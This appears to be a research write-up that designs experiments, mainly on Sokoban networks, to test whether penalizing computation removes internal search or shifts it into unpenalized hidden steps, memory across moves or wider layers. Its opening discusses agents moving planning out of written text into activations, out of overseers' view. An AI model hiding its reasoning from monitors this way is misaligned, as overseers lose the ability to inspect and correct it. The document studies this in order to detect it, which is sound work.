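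The remaining steps helped the model predict hard tokens. When Li and colleagues shifted the router towards fewer steps after training, the loss rose sharply on tokens that had been hard to predict and barely changed on easy ones. Shifting it towards more steps lowered the loss on the hard tokens. The router had also learned to use more steps after some words than others. The model nearly always took all three steps after "a", which many different words can follow, but skipped at least one in 74% of cases after "the".

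Suppose an agent's model can run hidden steps at each token, and the agent is penalized for each token of a written plan but not for hidden steps. It could drop a 60-token plan and instead run three hidden steps at each of the 20 tokens in its observation and action. The plan-token count would fall by 60, but the model would run 60 unpenalized hidden steps. The computation itself, and not only the work of planning, would have moved into the hidden steps.

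Li and colleagues did not test whether penalizing plan tokens moves computation into the activations. Their model predicts text and answers benchmark questions without writing any reasoning, so it has no written plans for a penalty to reduce. An experiment could penalize one group of agents for plan tokens alone and another for both plan tokens and hidden steps. If hidden steps increased only in the first group, and those agents lost more of their score when researchers removed the extra steps, the penalty would have moved useful computation from the text into the activations.

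## Comparing networks trained with and without the penalty

The six cases differ in what they penalised and what they measured, and none of them combines a penalty on computation with a test for search:

| Case | What carried a price | Tests of behaviour | Tests of internals | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with a ponder cost (Graves and later work) | Steps of computation, at many penalty strengths | Accuracy and step counts | Some probes, but no test for search | A task that clearly needs search |
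| Sokoban with extra thinking time (Guez and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues) | Moves in the game, but not ticks | Thinking-time gain, early pushes | Plan length and accuracy over thinking steps | Networks trained with a ponder cost |
| Sokoban with a cheaper way to wait (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Waiting steps, at four prices | Waiting, pacing, success rate | Only in the original network | A price on ticks, and probes on the retrained networks |
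| Plans inside Sokoban networks (Bush and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues) | Moves in the game, but not ticks | Blocked corridors, levels with two routes | Probes, interventions, weights | The same tests on a penalised network |
| Look-ahead in chess (Jenner and colleagues) | Nothing | Puzzles that need foresight | Patching, attention heads, probes | Any penalty, and a way to stop early |
| Language-model agents (Paglieri and colleagues) | Tokens in written plans | Score, frequency and length of plans | None | Forced and forbidden plans, and probes |

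The studies that examined a network's internals most closely did not penalize computation. Those that varied a penalty mostly counted steps and scored answers. Combining the two sets of results doesn't show whether a penalty reduces internal search, because a penalty that shortens digit-by-digit addition may have a quite different effect on a network that compares routes for a box.

A direct test needs networks that differ only in the penalty. A limited literature search found no experiment that trained such networks with and without a ponder cost and then tested both for internal search.

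### The closest experiment

In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) came closest to making this comparison. They trained agents that pass each observation through the same block of layers up to eight times before acting. After each pass, a halting output gives the probability of acting now. The reward trains both the choice of action and the choice of when to stop, and the loss includes a penalty on the expected number of passes.

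Across twelve tasks, including robot manipulation, mazes and a language task, the agents averaged 3.3 passes out of eight. Their mean reward beat the best agent with a fixed number of passes on seven tasks, fell short on four and tied on one. The experiments cover reward, the sources of any gain and other halting methods, but not whether the agents search, so the skipped passes could have contained search or something else.

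The results show why a test needs a control with a low fixed limit. On a task in which a robot arm picks up a cube, the agent with learned stopping scored 0.493 and the one that always ran eight passes scored 0.474. But an agent trained to run exactly four passes scored 0.491. The learned agent averaged about three and a half passes, so the four-pass agent was its closest match in running time, and it barely beat that agent. Salla and Stepputtis attribute most of the gain on this task to learned stopping, based on separate training runs with and without it. But the agents with learned stopping also ran more passes in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether they gained from choosing when to stop or from computing more.

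Salla and Stepputtis also trained their agents to predict future reward after every pass. On another task, which involves rare events, they attribute most of the improvement to this extra training signal. If a penalised network gets such a signal and its unpenalised counterpart doesn't, the comparison no longer isolates the penalty's effect.

A third lesson is that anyone testing such a network for search should record how many passes it runs during the test, because the number can differ from training. During training these agents stop at random, according to their halting probabilities, but in tests they stop at the first pass where the probability exceeds one half. If the probability is 0.4 at every pass, the expected number of passes in training is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6⁷, or about 2.5. In a test the agent would run all eight passes, because the probability never exceeds one half.

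### A design for Sokoban

Sokoban is a good setting for the missing experiment, because researchers already know what early pushes, pacing and rejected routes look like in networks without a ponder cost. They could start from DRC(3,3), the network with three recurrent layers, and replace its three fixed ticks per move with a halting output and a cap of twelve ticks. The experiment would need these groups:

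| Group | Penalty strength (τ) | Ticks per move | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0 | Learned, up to 12 | 5 |
| Penalised | 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 | Learned, up to 12 | 5 at each value |
| Low limit | 0 | Fixed, near the average of a penalised group | 5 |
| High limit | 0 | Always 12 | 5 |

That makes 35 networks. Training each for two billion game steps, as Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs, would take 70 billion steps in total.

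τ is measured in points of reward per tick. On a level with 30 moves, a network that always ran twelve ticks would lose 0.36 points at the lowest value of τ and 10.8 at the highest, which is more than the 10-point bonus for finishing. The range therefore runs from a mild penalty to one that should discourage always using all twelve ticks. Graves found that behaviour was quite sensitive to τ and that there was no obvious way to choose it, so a small pilot study should come first.

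He also observed that a network with no limit on its computation tends to ponder for as long as it can, so the unpenalised group will probably settle near its cap. If the cap is twelve ticks and a penalised network runs three, the penalty appears to remove nine, but with a cap of twenty it would appear to remove seventeen. The high-limit group helps because it shows how a network performs when it has no halting decision to learn.

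The penalty's effect also depends on whether it is added to the loss or subtracted from the reward. Salla and Stepputtis add it to the loss at positions the agent has already visited. This pushes the agent to stop computing sooner at those positions, but it doesn't discourage moves that lead to additional positions and so to more computation. A Sokoban network trained this way could run one tick per move and pace for six moves, and the penalty wouldn't discourage the pacing. Subtracting τ from the reward for every tick does discourage it, because each tick spent pacing lowers the total reward.

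All the penalised networks should also learn the game before the full penalty applies, since Sapunov's Sudoku networks failed when the penalty started at full strength. Butkus and colleagues kept their time penalty at zero for the first 20 of 150 passes through the training data and raised it over the next ten. A Sokoban experiment could use the same proportions.

The low-limit networks have few ticks but are not penalised for using them. If they resemble the penalised networks in every test, having few ticks is enough to explain the result, and the penalty itself adds nothing. The existing DRC(1,1) network is a poor substitute for this group because it also has one layer instead of three and 0.99 million parameters instead of 1.29 million. Taufeeque and colleagues found its training less stable, with large differences between runs, which suggests that networks with few ticks may need more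 than five seeds.

A fixed limit on ticks can't reproduce every effect of a computation penalty. Suppose one position in ten needs eight ticks and the others need one. A network that runs longer only on the hard positions can handle every position with an average of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 ticks. Salla and Stepputtis prove that, in a simplified model of this kind, every stopping schedule that has the same average but doesn't depend on the position loses some reward. A penalised Sokoban network could likewise search before a few dangerous pushes and follow rules everywhere else. Its average would be similar to that of the low-limit group, so the tests for search need to focus on the positions where it runs longest.

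### Equal training and equal success

Comparing the groups after every network has played the same number of game steps measures the whole effect of the penalty, including any loss of skill. But suppose the penalised network solves 70% of medium levels and the unpenalised one solves 77%. If the penalised network also considers fewer alternative routes, the reason might simply be that it is a weaker player.

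A second comparison matches the success rates by using a copy of the unpenalised network saved when it also solved 70%. The network of Taufeeque and colleagues reached that level after about a billion steps, half of its training. The earlier copy has had less training, though, and the thinking-time gain changes during training even without a penalty. In a third comparison, researchers train the penalised network for longer until it reaches 77%, if it can. A difference that appears in all three comparisons is hard to explain by skill or training time.

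Two networks with equal success rates may still solve different levels. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes policies (rules for choosing actions) as programs with a limit on running time. It proves that, in some cases, the best policy with a low limit matches the best policy overall on every training task but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many tasks that take more moves.

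The proof uses specially constructed tasks and does not directly apply to Sokoban. But it matches the intuition behind the hypothesis, that a network with limited time will learn heuristics that fit the training levels. A comparison of networks that do equally well on ordinary levels should therefore also include levels with longer corridors and unfamiliar traps, where a difference between rules and search could appear.

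### Parameters, computation and training data

Making an ordinary network deeper adds both parameters and computation. Ghugare and colleagues separated the two with a network that applies one recurrent block repeatedly, so ten steps use the same parameters as one. They compared it with a feedforward network that has about as many parameters but does less computation, and with a deep residual network that has the same effective depth but several times as many parameters.

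Here are the success rates after full training on two of their tasks. In Boxpick, an agent carries boxes to targets on a grid. In Lights Out, pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, and the agent must reach a given pattern.

| Task | Recurrent, 10 steps | Deep residual | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick (one of the hardest versions) | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Lights Out, 4 × 5 grid | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

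On Boxpick, both deep networks succeed and the shallow one doesn't, so the amount of computation seems to matter more than the number of parameters. On Lights Out, the residual network fails despite its depth and size. Reusing the same weights probably helps with a puzzle that requires repeating the same operation many times, but it isn't enough by itself. When Ghugare and colleagues put a plain residual block inside their recurrent design, extra steps no longer brought the same benefit. They conclude that the block needs a suitable structure, such as gates that control how much of the old state it keeps.

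This is a reason to vary only the number of ticks in the Sokoban experiment. A network with learned halting has the same parameters whether it runs two ticks or twelve. A control that replaced ticks with extra layers would change both the number of parameters and the reuse of weights.

Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison further because a network's own play determines its training data. A penalised network that often locks a level early sees few positions from the later stages of hard levels. It might then fail to learn search because it lacked that experience, even if the penalty itself would have allowed it.

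Ghugare and colleagues ran a yoked experiment, in which a passive agent learns from data that a separate, active agent collects. The largest improvement came when the passive agent used five recurrent steps, even though the active agent used only one. Data from a poor player was nearly enough to train a good one, so most of the benefit of extra computation came from what the network could compute rather than from better data. However, a one-step agent that learned from a five-step agent's data did worse than a one-step agent that learned from its own. They couldn't tell whether that agent lacked the capacity to use better data or suffered from learning from another agent's moves.

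A ponder cost could be tested with the same arrangement, by having a penalised and an unpenalised network both learn passively from a third network's games. Both would then see the same positions and share any handicap of learning from another player. If only the penalised network lacks signs of search, the penalty changed its computation directly rather than by changing the positions it trained on.

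### Lost search and unused search

A network that stops after three ticks might contain a search procedure that needs nine. The penalty would then have taught it to stop early without removing the procedure from its weights. To find out, researchers can run every network at its own halting point and also at forced counts of, say, one, three, six and twelve ticks. Hypothetical success rates on levels with unfamiliar traps show how the results might look:

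| Network | At its own halting point | Forced to 3 ticks | Forced to 12 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 80% (11 ticks) | 55% | 80% |
| Penalised network A | 55% (3 ticks) | 55% | 78% |
| Penalised network B | 55% (3 ticks) | 55% | 56% |
| Penalised network C | 79% (3 ticks) | 79% | 79% |

Network A can still search but no longer does. Anything that makes it run longer after training could bring the search back, which matters for safety. Network B does not improve with extra time. It may have lost the ability to search, or it may never have learned to produce a useful answer after the third tick, which is a general problem with forcing a network to take extra steps. Network C does in three ticks what the unpenalised network does in eleven, which could mean a more efficient search, good rules or more work in each tick.

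Further training can help researchers interpret network B. They could freeze its recurrent layers and train only the small final network that turns activations into moves, using activations from the later ticks. If success on the trap levels then rises towards 80%, and the same training on activations from tick three doesn't have this effect, the recurrent layers were still doing useful work that the final network wasn't using. If nothing improves, researchers could remove the penalty, train the whole network and compare its progress with a new network's. Fast recovery would suggest that much of the search machinery had survived, although a network that already recognises boxes and walls would have a head start even if it hadn't. Training every network to predict future reward after each tick, whether or not it would have stopped there, should also make the late ticks easier to interpret.

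Removing computation is an equally useful test. Salla and Stepputtis stopped their agents early in the states where the agents chose to run longest, and compared this with removing the same amount of computation in other states. In Sokoban, a network that searches before dangerous pushes should perform much worse after the first kind of cut than after the second. If both cuts hurt performance equally, the extra ticks probably served no special purpose in those states.

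Ghugare and colleagues offer a way to measure that damage move by move. Their value of compute over *n* moves is

(expected reward with the usual number of steps) − (expected reward with fewer steps for *n* moves, then the usual number again).

They measured the loss from using a one-step policy in place of a five-step one on Boxpick. The loss grew with *n*, peaked in the first half of an episode, and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their places. They attribute the peak to early choices being both difficult and important.

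A Sokoban network that searches should show peaks in this measure just before pushes that could make the level unsolvable, but a network that needs several ticks to recognise a complicated position would show them too. Researchers can use the measure to find the moments when computation matters, but they then have to examine the activations at those moments to tell whether the network is searching.

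### New probes for every network

A probe fitted to one network's activations generally won't work on another's, because networks trained from different starting points can store the same information in different channels. Each network therefore needs its own probes, trained on the same levels and with the same choice of settings. It also needs its own baselines, from probes on the raw board and on an untrained network with the same architecture.

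The choice of labels also matters, because a network that follows simple rules may be easier to predict. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing probes on levels where both networks make the same moves, so the labels are identical. These levels will tend to be easier, so a second comparison on hard levels is still necessary.

Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each level out of their probe data because the plan was still forming. That is sensible for reading a finished plan, but a comparison of how networks form plans needs those steps. The comparison should also probe the activations after every layer, because a penalised network might go through the same stages in fewer ticks.

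Interventions raise a similar problem of scale. The intervention strength that worked best for Taufeeque and colleagues ranged from 10 for the player's direction to 40 for the next box. Stronger changes could make the network act at random, and weaker ones could fail to have the intended effect. If researchers used the same strength for networks trained with and without the penalty, a network with larger activations would seem to depend less on its plan. Researchers should choose the strength separately for each network on one set of levels, measure the effect on another set, and subtract the effect of random changes of the same size.

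Causal effects show only how much each network depends on its plan, so evidence about search has to come from the levels where the obvious route for a box is blocked. If a network drops that route, researchers would change the activations that represent the obstacle to hide it from the network. A network that evaluates the route should then keep it.

This measurement shows whether the penalty weakened the Sokoban network's process for rejecting one route and adopting another. It is useful whether or not the unpenalised network searches, which researchers disagree about.

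### Computation outside the price

The simplest check is to count ticks per level as well as ticks per move. If an unpenalised network runs three ticks on each of 30 moves, it uses 90 ticks. A penalised network that runs two ticks per move but takes 42 moves, because it paces or wanders, uses 84. That is a third fewer ticks per move but only 7% fewer in total. Training should discourage this because the penalty is part of the reward, but it is easy to check directly.

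A network can also continue a computation from one move to the next. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* compares a two-layer and a four-layer Sokoban network that use about the same total computation per move. Both make a single pass through their layers per move and carry their memory forward. Probes for the player's future movements at first found more of the plan in the four-layer network, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost identically. The two-layer network apparently spread over several moves the computation that the four-layer network did in one.

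A network penalised for each tick could do the same during safe moves, such as a walk along a corridor. It would still incur the penalty, but it could run the minimum number of ticks on every move and never show a long pause. To detect this, researchers can erase the network's memory after each move and measure how much its success rate falls. Every network's rate will fall somewhat, because the memory also holds its finished plan. If the rate falls much more for the penalised network than for the unpenalised one, the penalised network probably relies more on unfinished computation from earlier moves. Researchers can check this by using probes to track whether its plan keeps changing as it walks.

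Width is harder to measure, because a layer with 32 channels performs the same arithmetic whether or not all of them are useful. Butkus and colleagues estimated how many channels a network used by removing those with the smallest weights until accuracy fell below 98% of its above-chance level. By this measure, their heaviest penalty on breadth reduced the average number of channels used per layer from about 33 to seven.

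Suppose the same procedure found that an unpenalised Sokoban network used 20 channels per layer for nine ticks, and a penalised one used 30 channels for three. The work in such a layer grows roughly with the square of the number of channels, because each output channel is computed from every input channel. The useful work is then 20² × 9 = 3,600 units for the unpenalised network and 30² × 3 = 2,700 for the penalised one. The penalised network uses two-thirds fewer ticks but does only a quarter less useful work. The estimate is reliable only if researchers add noise during training, as Butkus and colleagues did.

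Researchers could also repeat the full sweep with half as many channels. If penalised networks stay accurate by doing more in each tick, halving the channels should reduce their accuracy more than that of unpenalised networks. This would not prove hidden search, because precomputed rules also take up channel capacity. Reading the network's activations after every layer on the levels with blocked routes would show whether the extra channels hold alternatives that the network later discards.

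### How many levels and how many networks

Suppose extra thinking steps raise the unpenalised network's success rate from 60% to 65% and the penalised network's from 60% to 61%. The gains are 5 points and 1 point, so they differ by 4. If researchers measure each of the four rates on *n* levels and treat all the samples as independent, the standard error of this difference is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.61 × 0.39) / *n*] = √(0.9454 / *n*).

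With 1,000 levels per rate, the standard error is about 3.1 points and the 95% confidence interval is roughly −2 to 10, so the data would be compatible with no difference. With 50,000 levels, the standard error is about 0.43 points and the interval is about 3.1 to 4.9. Both sample sizes are realistic, since Bush and colleagues measured the gain from thinking time on 1,000 medium levels and the standard medium validation set contains 50,000.

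Testing a network on the same levels with and without thinking steps makes the estimate more precise, because most levels have the same result both times. Only the levels that change contribute to the uncertainty. Suppose the unpenalised network newly solves 7% of levels and newly fails 2%, while the penalised one newly solves 3% and newly fails 2%. The variance of each gain is

(share newly solved + share newly failed − gain²) / *n*,

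which gives 0.0875 / *n* for the first network and 0.0499 / *n* for the second. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of the difference drops from 3.1 points to about 1.2. The same 4-point difference is now more than three standard errors from zero, without a single additional level.

All of this concerns two particular networks. The hypothesis is about what the penalty does to networks in general, and two networks trained in exactly the same way can differ by chance. If the gains of identically trained networks typically vary by 2 points (one standard deviation), comparing a single pair has a standard error of about 2.8 points from this source alone. Testing them on more levels doesn't reduce it, but training more networks does:

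| Networks per group | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 points | ± 4.5 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | ± 2.9 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | ± 1.9 points |

With three networks per group, the margin of error is larger than the 4-point difference. Five per group would be just about enough in this example. Butkus and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting of the time penalty when they varied only that penalty. The 2-point figure is an assumption, so the pilot study should estimate it before anyone decides how many networks to train.

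The experiment would also produce dozens of comparisons, including probe scores and pacing, at four values of τ, and some would look significant by chance. Researchers should choose one or two main measures in advance, such as errors on unfamiliar trap levels and the effect of hiding an obstacle, and look for a trend across all four values.

### Reading the results

No single measurement identifies any of the four explanations for a lower step count: rules in place of search, the same search with less waste, search in unpriced computation, or a worse network. Several of them together can, although some patterns would remain ambiguous:

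| Pattern in the penalised networks | Best reading | How clear? |
|---|---|---|
| They solve familiar levels but fail unfamiliar traps, even with forced ticks and retrained outputs. No rejected routes appear in any layer, and total work falls. | Rules have replaced search | Fairly clear |
| They avoid unfamiliar traps and consider fewer routes. Hiding an obstacle still changes which route they keep, and total work falls. | The same search with less waste | Fairly clear |
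| Ticks fall, but rejected routes now appear between layers or across moves. Erasing memory or narrowing the layers does unusual damage. | Search has moved to unpriced computation | Fairly clear |
| They fail simple levels and trap levels alike, and forced ticks help with neither. | The network is worse | Ambiguous, because general damage could hide a loss of search |
| They fail traps at their own halting point but avoid them with forced ticks, and rejected routes appear in the later ticks. | Search survives but goes unused | Clear about what the weights contain, ambiguous about whether the penalty has made the network safer |
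| They gain less from thinking time at equal success, and nothing else differs. | Any of the first three explanations | Ambiguous |
| Probe scores or causal effects fall, but behaviour on traps does not change. | The network may store its plan in another form | Ambiguous |
| They make the wrong push although the activations contain a route that would have prevented it. | Another preference may have overridden look-ahead, as in the chess network | Ambiguous, and not evidence of lost search |
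| They match the low-limit networks on every test. | Short running time explains the result | Ambiguous about whether a price has any effect of its own |
| The unpenalised networks show no rejected routes either. | There was no detectable search to reduce | The hypothesis remains untested |
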